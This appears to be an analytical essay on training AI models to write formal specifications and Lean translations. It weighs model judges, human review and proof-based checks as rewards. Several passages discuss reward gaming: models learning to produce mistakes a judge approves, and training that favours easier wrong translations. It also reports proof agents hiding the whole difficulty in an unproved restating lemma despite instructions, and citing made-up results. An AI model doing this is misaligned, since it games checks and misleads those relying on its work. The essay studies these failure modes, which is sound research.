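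*AIProver* (2026) gives half credit to a translation that is provably weaker or stronger than the reference, so such a translation scores higher than an unrelated statement.

*AIProver* also fixes a flaw in BEq+, a widely used equivalence check that tries a longer series of tactics. BEq+ can match two different theorems just by proving each one separately. For example, "$3 + 0 = 3$" and "$n + 0 = n$ for every $n$" would count as equivalent, although the first is only a special case of the second. AlphaProof limits the same problem by giving its equivalence checks a small computing budget. *AIProver* checks whether either statement is provable alone before it accepts a match.

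None of these checks helps if the reference is wrong. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts examine the human-written Lean statements in two benchmarks. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet statements. A reward that used one of these faulty statements as its reference would give zero to a faithful translation and full marks to one that repeated the mistake.

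### A compiler and a judge

ReForm, a different system from Re:Form, translates mathematical problems into Lean, and its training needs no reference statement. *Mathesis* (2025) had already trained a Lean translator with the group-relative method, using feedback on both syntax and meaning. ReForm adds self-criticism within a single answer. The model writes a formal statement, assesses in words whether it matches the problem, and rewrites it until no faults turn up in the assessment.

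The final statement gets a reward of 1 if Lean's compiler accepts it as well formed and CriticLean-14B, a model trained to judge such translations, classifies it as having the same meaning as the problem. Otherwise the reward is 0. The judge is needed because the compiler would accept a well-typed statement that had the wrong price for donuts.

With only this reward, a model could write empty criticism and still succeed. Chen and colleagues therefore have a second judge, Qwen3-235B, award 1 or 0 to each assessment along the way. The *return* for round $t$ combines its own reward with what follows:

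$$G_t = \operatorname{clip}(r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1},\; r_{\min},\; r_{\max})$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1, and clipping keeps the result within the range of a single reward, in this case 0 to 1. The method then compares each return with all the others for the same problem, so different parts of one answer can get different advantages.

Suppose the model correctly finds an error in its first draft, wrongly approves the second, and submits it. The rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so the first round has a return of 1, whereas a single score for the final statement would give the whole answer 0. Clipping matters for longer answers because, with $\gamma = 0.9$, three accurate assessments followed by a correct statement would otherwise give the first round a return of 3.44.

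This is similar to Kim and Yun's separate scores for proof steps, except that the intermediate verdicts come from a model instead of Lean. The table shows how much the training improved the 8-billion-parameter version, measured by the share of statements that Qwen3-235B judged faithful.

| Training | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 85.2% | 62.3% | 49.4% | 30.0% |
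| Reinforcement learning, no reward for assessments | 87.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 65.6% | 57.3% | 46.7% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise in the last column is from 9 problems to 14. The full method averaged 64.3% over the four benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for the best earlier system of the same size. Reinforcement learning accounts for about half of that difference, since the supervised version averaged 56.7%.

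### How often judges are right

To test the judges, Chen and colleagues had experts label 859 pairs of problems and Lean statements. In the table, precision is the share of statements approved by the judge that the experts called faithful, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the judge approved.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 84.4% | 96.9% |
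| Qwen3-235B | 82.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
| CriticLean-14B | 79.1% | 80.7% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.2% | 75.7% | 93.3% |

These figures imply that CriticLean-14B approved about a third of the unfaithful statements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about half, and GPT-5 fewer than a fifth. This error rate matters more for training than overall accuracy does, because a model can learn to produce the mistakes a judge approves. These judges all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

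*CriticLean* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train critics on pairs of problems and Lean statements that experts had labelled, 2,000 as correct and 2,000 as incorrect. A critic received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label. This reward is exact, but only relative to labels that people have already supplied. For supervised training, the developers added examples by having Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors from an expert checklist into correct statements.

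The trained critics beat many larger models on the project's own benchmark of 500 pairs. That benchmark is partly easier than a judge's task, because 50 of its 250 incorrect statements don't compile. On the 859 pairs from Chen and colleagues, CriticLean-14B scored below three of the general models in the table.

Judges also differ in strictness. *FormalScience* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on about 6,000 verdicts each. The correlation between their verdicts was only 0.28 to 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In over 95% of their disagreements about translations by the two strongest systems, GPT-4.1-mini accepted the translation and the smaller model rejected it. A comparison with human labels would be needed to show which judge was right.

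Developers can make a judge more thorough by splitting its task into steps. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), the judge first copies each condition and conclusion of the source text as a separate item, then looks for each one in the formal statement. For `Max`, listing "the result is an element of the array" would expose the weak specification. The judge runs three times, and two unfavourable votes reject the statement. The researchers finalised the judge's instructions after comparing it with human annotators, so they caution that its agreement rates may not carry over to new cases.

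Repeated votes increase the number of model calls. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) evaluates each translation three times with each of three large models. Doing the same for the 8,192 attempts in one iteration of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would take 73,728 calls.

### Learning from a judge that makes mistakes

Defenders of these rewards can reply that a judge doesn't have to be right every time. Let $a$ be the probability that it approves a faithful statement, $b$ the probability that it approves an unfaithful one, and $q$ the share of a model's statements that are faithful. The average reward is

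$$b + (a - b)\,q$$

As long as $a$ is greater than $b$, a more faithful model earns a higher average reward. With CriticLean-14B's rates of about 0.87 and 0.34, each percentage point increase in faithful statements raises the average reward by about half a percentage point, compared with a full point under a perfect judge.

This argument assumes that $b$ stays the same as the model changes. Suppose the judge approves 20% of most unfaithful statements but 95% of those that wrongly assume a variable is positive. Such statements would receive more reward than faithful ones, and training would make them more common. We could not predict this from the average error rate at the start.

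Real judges do repeat the same kind of mistake. *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026) used a language model to match written theorems with statements in Lean's mathematical library. The researchers examined 108 "exact match" verdicts and found that 103 were right. They attribute the errors to randomness, but three of the five confused results about schemes (objects studied in algebraic geometry) with results about generalizations of schemes. Training could exploit a recurring error like this even if the judge is right 95% of the time.

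A judge can also become less accurate as the translation model changes, which happens with every update in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) cites evidence that judges trained on the output of older translation models lose accuracy on newer ones.

ReForm's results support the defenders, though not conclusively. Over 400 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.47, and the share of PutnamBench statements that Qwen3-235B judged faithful rose from 47% to 57%. Qwen3-235B is a partly independent check, because during training it scored the model's assessments but not the final statements.

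Chen and colleagues also had people evaluate the trained 8-billion-parameter model. They found 86.1% of its miniF2F statements and 69.4% of its ProofNet statements correct, close to Qwen3-235B's 87.7% and 65.6%. The model had therefore not learned to write statements that only a model judge would accept. CriticLean-14B, the judge used for the reward, gave the same figure as the human reviewers on ProofNet but a higher figure of 92.2% on miniF2F.

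That last figure is higher than CriticLean-14B's error rates can explain. On the 859 labelled pairs, it approved only 87.3% of faithful statements, so even a perfect translator should have scored about 87%. Perhaps miniF2F statements are easier to recognize as faithful, or perhaps the translator had learned to write in a way that CriticLean-14B is more likely to approve.

Chen and colleagues report no human evaluation of the model before reinforcement learning, so only automatic judges measure how much it improved. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the model gained about six problems on each of the two benchmarks that people checked. The gains were larger on PutnamBench and AIME 2025, which people did not check. Chen and colleagues argue that those larger gains far exceed the noise in the judge's verdicts, but their calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random.

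All of these judges worked on mathematical problems that state their whole claim, so a careful reader could in principle reach the right verdict. That weakens the argument that specification writing has no oracle, at least for translating theorems. For an ambiguous request such as "remove duplicates", a judge could approve both interpretations, and the reward would then not favor the one the user meant. It could also prefer one interpretation, and training would then push the model toward the judge's preference.

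## Human review of specifications

A person who asks a model to "remove duplicates" can say which of two readings they meant, if they have already decided, whereas a model judge can only guess. People can also read a formal statement and judge whether it makes the claim they wanted. If they do this reliably and cheaply enough, human review gives specification writing an oracle, though not an automatic one.

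### Short statements and long proofs

Miranda bases his case for human review on a difference in length. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages, and most people could never check it. In Lean, the statement takes two lines:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A reviewer checking a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem has to confirm that the variables are natural numbers, that `a`, `b` and `c` are positive, that the exponent is greater than 2, and that the conclusion is `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`. Without `0 < a`, the statement would be false, because $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. If `n = 3` replaced `2 < n`, the statement would be true but cover only one exponent, and Lean would accept a proof of this much easier theorem. A reader who knows the original theorem would probably spot the change within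 a minute.

In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda (2026) argues that people should concentrate on the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and leave checking the proof to Lean. He concedes that translating statements into formal language is hard and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is "worse than no proof at all". His example is QEDBench, a benchmark that used more than 1,000 hours of PhD-level grading to measure how well models judge proofs written in ordinary language. He argues that if the proofs had been formal, Lean could have checked them, and the graders could have spent those hours checking whether each theorem was the intended one.

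Reviewing a formal statement could take much less time than reviewing its proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that they believed the 166-page proof but found it very hard to read. If a referee needed an hour per page, and a specialist needed eight hours to compare the Lean statement and every definition it uses with the official problem, reviewing the statement would take about a twentieth as long.

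Even if reviewers confirm that a formal specification states the intended theorem, the formal proof may not match the written one. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* that he still thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. The mismatch therefore matters to anyone who wants to rely on an argument in the written proof, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

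Hansen also argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. If so, no program can replace the human reader for every text. But a result about all texts is weak evidence of how hard a particular theorem is to translate.

Experts find errors in specifications that Lean can't detect. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalizes whole research papers and may revise a statement while trying to prove it. After the system had proved everything in 20 papers on mathematical optimization, four specialists compared the Lean statements with the originals, two to each paper. They found 21 unfaithful statements in seven of the papers.

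Small programs are usually not much longer than their specifications. The repaired specification of `Max` has three clauses, and the loop it describes is hardly longer. A programmer could read the code in about the same time, so reviewing the specification instead would have to save effort in some other way.

### Asking about examples

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system in which the user judges single test cases. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests for the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user a test that some programs pass and others fail. The user answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the request doesn't define a result for that input. If the answer is "right" or "wrong", TiCoder discards the programs that contradict it and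 chooses another test.

To choose a test $t$, it counts the remaining programs that pass, $G_t^+$, and those that fail, $G_t^-$, and computes

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

Suppose a user asks for the elements common to two lists. Three of five candidate programs return each common element once, and the other two keep repeats. All five return [2,3] for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], so a test asserting that result scores 0 and would waste the user's time. A test asserting that [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2] scores 2/3. If the user says it is wrong, the two programs that keep repeats are ruled out. When each question splits the remaining candidates evenly, five answers are enough to choose among 32 programs, and 20 among about a million.

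Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks. In each task they had to find the one correct program among five. The correct one came from a benchmark, and GPT-3.5 had written the four wrong ones. Each participant used a different assistant for each task:

| Assistant | Tasks judged correctly | Mean time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
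|---|---|---|---|
| Five programs, no questions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| User accepts or rejects two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| User supplies the output for two inputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Part of the gain comes from having fewer programs to read, because correct answers removed one or two of the wrong programs. The study is also small and uses a model that newer ones have long surpassed, but it examines how people judge code, which depends less on the model.

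People also made mistakes on single examples. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test giving the correct answer for [1,2,4,6], which is 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. After an error like this, TiCoder discards every correct program.

In a larger evaluation, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a reference program that answers every question correctly. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, GPT-4-32k's top suggestion was correct for 67.1% of problems before any yes-or-no answers, 81.6% after one, and 83.7% after five. Real users make mistakes, so the researchers call these results an upper bound.

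The same procedure works on specifications. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the candidates are formulas in a temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. A user may know how a delivery robot should behave but be unable to write such formulas. The user instead labels sample runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and each label eliminates every formula that disagrees with it. The method can start from millions of formulas, though in the published example a simulated teacher supplies the labels. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) likewise suggests that users check concrete tests when they lack the expertise to read the specification.

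Questions chosen by disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. If every specification in the pool permits an empty list of common elements, the system will never ask the user about one. To catch such a mistake, the system would also have to ask about some deliberately wrong outputs on which the candidates agree, which would give the user more questions to answer.

### The error that expert reviewers missed

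GPT-4's Dafny specification for common elements, which expert reviewers labelled strong, shows how such a mistake can get past people who read the formula. Its first clause is

```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

The arrow `==>` means "if … then", so the clause restricts what may be in the result without requiring anything to be there. An empty result satisfies it. The repair changes one symbol:

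```
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

With `<==>`, which means "if and only if", an empty result for [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] fails because it leaves out 4 and 5.

The experts who built the dataset had read each specification and labelled it wrong, weak or strong, and they labelled this one strong. Lahiri's automatic test found two more that they had overrated. One, for removing the elements of one array from another, allowed an empty result for the same reason and needed the same repair. The other, for the largest difference between two elements, only set an upper bound.

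Reviewers did catch other errors. One problem asked for every repeated number to be removed, but GPT-4 wrote a specification for keeping one copy of each, and the reviewers correctly labelled it wrong. In all, the test showed that they had been too generous with at least 3 of the 64 specifications it could check. That error rate is low for a dataset, but two of the three errors had the same cause, and a model in training could learn to repeat a mistake that reviewers overlook.

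### How well people judge specifications

The best recent evidence comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw a short function, its description and an assertion that a language model had written about the function's result. They had to say whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function was correct.

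Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and neither programming experience nor practice writing assertions predicted accuracy. Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

A plain-English explanation made no significant difference, even when it matched the assertion exactly. Readers whose explanation left out a condition were less accurate than readers given an exact one, and more confident than readers given none.

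In this experiment, an "incorrect" assertion is one that is too strict, meaning it fails on some output that the function's description allows. A "correct" assertion may still be too weak. For example, the function with the widest gap in accuracy returns the sorted common elements of two lists. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, while only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. But the correct assertion requires only that every returned element be in both lists and that the result be sorted without repeats, so it permits an empty list, as do the incorrect assertion and GPT-4's Dafny specification. The 92% therefore answered correctly but approved a specification that should not be used for verification.

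To measure weakness separately, the researchers asked readers how completely each assertion described the function. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of bugs the assertion could detect. Readers had some sense of which specifications were stronger but could not rank them reliably. They also tended to do worse on assertions containing an implication, the construct at fault in the Dafny example.

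An earlier experiment found a similar bias towards accepting. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a specification in signal temporal logic, which states what must hold during given periods. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They were right 45% of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing among three possible answers. They were mostly right about valid specifications, but mostly wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Neither an indented English version nor a decision tree was significantly easier to judge than the raw formula.

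This task is harder than Miranda's, because participants had to work out the consequences of a specification instead of comparing it with a sentence. But a reviewer must do something similar to notice that an empty list satisfies a formula. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed people could easily interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

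Two studies with better news for human review asked for something other than a verdict on correctness:

- *Viverra* (2026) tested whether assertions that a verifier had already proved help people understand C programs. Crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions more accurately when they could see them. Each question concerned a fact that one of the assertions stated, so the result shows that people can learn from true assertions, and it leaves open whether they would notice a false or weak one.
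- *SpecSyn* (2026) had 17 graduate students, all trained in a specification language for C, rate how well specifications captured what a program was meant to do. Their ratings of the system's output and of the reference specifications did not differ significantly. Either the two were equally good or the readers couldn't tell them apart.

### What human verdicts would cost

Participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment spent an average of 133.5 seconds on each question, which can be used to estimate the cost of human verdicts as a reward. The assumptions are that a verdict takes that long, that someone who can read Lean or Dafny costs $100 an hour, and that a training run has 400 iterations, as in ReForm's reinforcement learning, with 8,192 attempts in each, as in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. Questions about single tests are assumed to take 30 seconds each.

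| Use of human verdicts | Verdicts | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every attempt in the full run | 3,276,800 | 121,500 | $12.2 million |
| Score eight attempts at each of SpecRL's 4,389 training programs, once | 35,112 | 1,300 | $130,000 |
| Approve or reject five tests for each of those programs | 21,945 | 183 | $18,000 |
| Label 859 statements twice to measure a judge's error rates | 1,718 | 64 | $6,400 |
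| Read 100 statements that the judge approved, at ten points in the run | 1,000 | 37 | $3,700 |

A large AI company could pay even the first of these bills, but the delay would be harder to accept. Fifty reviewers working in parallel would need six hours for each iteration, or about 2,400 hours for the whole run, which is more than a working year. The option in the second row is affordable but expensive next to SpecRL's altered outputs, which cost about $250 to prepare.

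All these figures assume short specifications. Expert work on Lean can take far longer. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four specialists needed about eight person-months to mark which parts of each text corresponded to which parts of its formalization, and where they differed. Slower verdicts would increase the time needed to score attempts and to check a judge in the same proportion, so scoring the full run would still take about 1,900 times as much expert time as measuring the judge's error rates.

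Human review would be a noisy reward as well as an expensive one. If reviewers approve 74% of correct specifications and 51% of incorrect ones, each percentage point increase in correct specifications raises the average reward by only 0.23 points. For CriticLean-14B, the model judge used in ReForm's training, the increase was about half a point, though on a different task. A majority vote among three independent reviewers would raise accuracy on correct specifications to 83% but leave it at about 49% on incorrect ones. Where nine in ten reviewers make the same mistake, as with the common-elements assertion, the majority would be wrong 97% of the time.

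Human verdicts are therefore more useful for checking a proxy than for replacing it. *Beyond Compilation* uses them to check a test that accepts a Lean statement only if it compiles and two judges from different model families both approve it. In a random audit, the test agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time, and most of its errors were rejections of faithful statements. People also reviewed all roughly 67 statements by the project's own agent that compiled but failed the test, and confirmed errors in about 54. The researchers then used these labels to validate a pair of newer models, which reviewed the failures of seven other systems.

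During training, the statements most worth reading are those the judge has approved, because the model learns to produce more of them. Suppose that 5% of the approved statements contain the same mistake. A random sample of 100 approved statements has a 99.4% chance of including at least one with the mistake. If a reviewer notices each instance 49% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is still 92%. If the reviewer notices each instance only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 39%.

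More careful review would improve those odds, and a small sample makes it affordable. For their benchmark for judges, Chen and colleagues had two experts review each statement independently and explain every error in writing, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Spending an hour on each of the 1,000 sampled statements would cost $100,000, less than 1% of the cost of spending two minutes scoring every attempt. In that hour, a reviewer could also try wrong outputs one by one, including the empty list.

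## The argument that mathematical training also improves specification writing

Tests, agreement checks, model judges and human reviewers all supply a reward for writing specifications. Developers might not need such a reward if mathematical training, which already has a nearly exact one, also improves specification writing. The argument has four parts. Provers write their own formal statements while searching for a proof. They can also refute false statements written by others. The laboratories that build provers also train translators. Finally, practice in Lean and in careful reasoning may carry over to specification writing.

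### Lemmas as practice

A long proof needs lemmas, intermediate statements that the prover proves first and then uses. The prover usually has to come up with them itself. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. In this system, the general language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes Lean proofs and can pass individual steps to AlphaProof.

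The example is problem 125 in a catalogue of questions left by Paul Erdős. Take the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, and add each number in the first set to each in the second. The question is whether the sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers. AlphaProof failed to prove a lemma that would imply the answer is no. Gemini then wrote two smaller lemmas. The first is that some powers of 3 and 4 lie very close together, and the second describes the gaps between the sums at that scale. AlphaProof proved both, and then proved the original lemma.

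Proof search constrains a lemma from two sides. If $T$ is the theorem and $L$ the lemma, the proof succeeds only if

$$\text{known facts} \vdash L \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{known facts},\, L \vdash T$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". A lemma that claims too much is usually false, so the first condition fails. A lemma that claims too little doesn't yield the theorem, so the second fails. A verifier, by contrast, penalizes a specification only for claiming too much. Loop invariants are under the same double pressure as lemmas, so a model that learns to write good invariants is practising a skill very close to specification writing.

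However, both conditions refer to $T$. Under the weak postcondition for `Max`, a prover gains nothing by writing an invariant that `m` is an element of the array. The invariant becomes useful only after somebody adds the missing clause to the specification. Proof reward therefore teaches a model to write statements that help prove a given goal, and a lemma has no intended meaning beyond that use.

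Tsoukalas and colleagues examined unfinished proofs that a second language model had rated highly for qualities such as plausibility and clarity. In many of them, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and explicit instructions did not stop it. Other unfinished proofs relied on "established results" that the agent had made up. Lean would have given all of these proofs a reward of 0, so training on its verdicts would not have encouraged them. This gives the by-product view limited support, because a checker penalizes empty lemmas and a language model's ratings may not.

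### Refuting a bad translation

A strong prover can also find faults in statements that it did not write. If a textbook theorem is known to be true and the prover disproves its formal version, the translation must be wrong. If the prover derives a contradiction from the hypotheses, nothing satisfies them and the theorem is only vacuously true. The error can then be reported to the person who wrote the statement, or used as a penalty if a model in training wrote it.

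*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. The collection relies partly on this method: AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. People who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations, which are formal statements that do not capture the intended mathematics. Provers, other tools and reviewers have together led to 291 corrections.

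One correction was to the definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean treats a polynomial as having infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. The original definition required these to be odd too, so no polynomial met it. Any theorem about all such polynomials was therefore trivially true, which a prover can show in a few steps.

The method also works for programs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave general-purpose AI agents the 161 problems of CLEVER, a Lean benchmark for verified code. Each agent wrote a specification from a description and then tried to prove it equivalent to the benchmark's reference. If the two differed, the agent had to argue which was at fault, with a counterexample where possible. The audit found faults in 80 of the references, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding.

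A successful proof sometimes reveals a flaw in how the problem was worded. AlphaProof Nexus first settled Erdős problem 125 with "density" read as natural density, the limit of a set's share of the first $N$ whole numbers as $N$ grows. That limit need not exist. For example, the share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 keeps moving between about 1/9 and 5/9, so the set of these numbers has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9 but no natural density. After the proof exposed the ambiguity, the problem's wording changed to "lower density", and the agent solved that version too.

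However, refutation can catch a translation only if it is false or contradictory. A later audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, all of them solved problems or simpler supporting results, found 14 that were unfaithful:

- 4 were unprovable as written.
- 3 were weaker than the intended claim.
- 7 had shifted slightly in meaning but remained valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.

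A prover could have exposed at most the first 4, and AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in any of its evaluation runs. Earlier attempts may already have removed the errors that were easiest to refute, so provers would probably find more in fresh translations. If a prover refutes the formal statement of an open conjecture, the translation may be wrong or the conjecture itself may be false.

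### Erdős problem 124

In one case that mathematicians have described in detail, a prover settled an easier question than the one in the original paper. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, to prove the *Formal Conjectures* version of Erdős problem 124. In the Zulip Chat Archive thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct before everyone got excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of the problems, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

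Both versions start from a set of bases, each at least 3, for which the sum of $1/(d-1)$ over all bases $d$ is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1$. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

In the easier version, the powers include $d^0 = 1$, so every base contributes a 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the available numbers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. A known result called Brown's criterion says that such a list produces every positive whole number if each term is at most 1 more than the sum of the terms before it. To check this, let $x$ be the next term, and suppose that base $d$ has already contributed its powers up to $d^{m-1}$. Its next power, $d^m$, is still to come, so it is at least $x$. The powers that $d$ has contributed add up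 to

$$1 + d + \dots + d^{m-1} = \frac{d^m - 1}{d - 1} \ge \frac{x-1}{d-1}$$

Summing over the bases gives at least $x - 1$, which is what the criterion requires. For example, the terms before 16 add up to 26.

The harder version excludes the 1s, and more generally all powers with exponents below any chosen value, and it requires that the bases have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and cannot produce 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The same calculation guarantees only that the earlier terms add up to at least $x - 4$, which is 3 less than the criterion requires, so the short proof fails. Bloom wrote that Aristotle's solution does not appear to address this version.

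The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, and the easier one from two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the question in 1997, but called this "pure speculation". He accepted the result as a correct proof of something Erdős had asked. The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which would normally have weakened the theorem, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

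Suppose a laboratory wants a translation of the 1996 conjecture, but its translator produces the 1997 version. No prover can refute the 1997 version, because it is true. If the laboratory rewards translations that its prover can settle, it will reward this wrong translation but not the correct one.

The same thing can happen whenever the wrong version is easier. Suppose that 10% of translations are wrong, and that a prover solves half of those but only 2% of the faithful ones. Then about 74% of the solved statements are wrong translations.

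*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on a large scale. The researchers ran an AI research agent on 700 Erdős problems that the catalogue listed as open. Of the 200 candidate solutions that experts could mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem that Erdős had evidently meant. Most of the other 50 resulted from definitions that the agent had not been given, such as which of two operations called "convolution" a problem referred to. Some resulted from errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers. None were faulty Lean translations, because the agent worked in ordinary language. The researchers note that formal verification can't help with any of these failures.

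Proving an unintended version of a problem can still lead to the intended one if the person who posed it is available. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version of problem 57 from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, using real-valued functions. The correction came from Green, who told Tsoukalas and colleagues that he had meant complex values. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended statement, the researchers formalized the claim that it worked, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that claim.

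A prover can do more of the checking itself if someone gives it known facts to test. For conjectures about number sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues made the agent prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's first few known terms before it tried the conjecture. These are ordinary test cases in Lean, so they can reveal a wrong definition but not a wrong conjecture about a correctly defined sequence. People still reviewed the resulting proofs to check that the formal statements were faithful.

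### Laboratories need translators

Mathematics laboratories have a reason to improve translation, since a proof of the wrong theorem is of little use to a mathematician. Google DeepMind and others have already trained translators. Progress in proof search directly helps this work, because a better prover can determine whether two statements are equivalent in more cases, which makes the translator's reward more accurate. On this view, investment in mathematics leads to better specifications whether or not training on proof reward itself improves specification writing.

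That may be true, but it describes a second training programme with its own data and its own reward, which depends on trusted statements or expert labels. If proof training improved translation by itself, we would expect the two skills to advance together, but Chen and colleagues motivate their translator by saying that provers have made remarkable progress while translation has become a "critical bottleneck". Miranda draws the same contrast and calls the proof the "tractable end" of the work.

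Laboratories may also need automatic translation less than it seems. Provers can train on unfaithful statements, and a famous open problem requires only one faithful statement, which people can write. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used an existing statement from *Formal Conjectures*, with changes only to things like imports and notation. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that, for Erdős problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". Automatic translation is most needed when laboratories want faithful versions of many results, such as all those in a textbook or benchmark.

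Even a translator trained for such work gets little practice in noticing that a request like "remove duplicates" has two readings.

### Knowing Lean and reading carefully

Some proof-writing skills should carry over to specification writing, even without a reward for it. A model that has written thousands of Lean proofs has worked with subtraction that stops at zero, division that rounds down, and Lean's rules for parsing expressions. It may therefore avoid some mistakes that beginners make when writing specifications. Practice in checking every case of a proof could also make it more likely to account for empty arrays and other special inputs.

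The 291 corrections in *Formal Conjectures* give a rough idea of how much this might help:

| Source of the error | Corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax, or the way it represents numbers and other objects | 112 | 38% |
| Misstating an explicit source, for example by dropping a hypothesis | 140 | 48% |
| Conventions that the source left unstated | 23 | 8% |
| Mistakes in the source itself | 16 | 5% |

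Knowledge of Lean is most relevant to the errors in the first row, and careful reading to those in the second. Those in the last two rows require knowing what the author meant, which proof practice doesn't teach. The proportions would differ for software, where much more is left unstated, and they cover only errors that contributors found and fixed.

A model that has learned about a trap won't necessarily avoid it, though. Proof training rewards a model for exploiting such quirks. When a careless translation makes $1/1983^3$ equal to 0, a good prover uses that to finish the proof in one line. A specification writer must use the same knowledge to recognize that the formula no longer matches the original problem. Whether training a model to do the first also teaches it to do the second is an empirical question.

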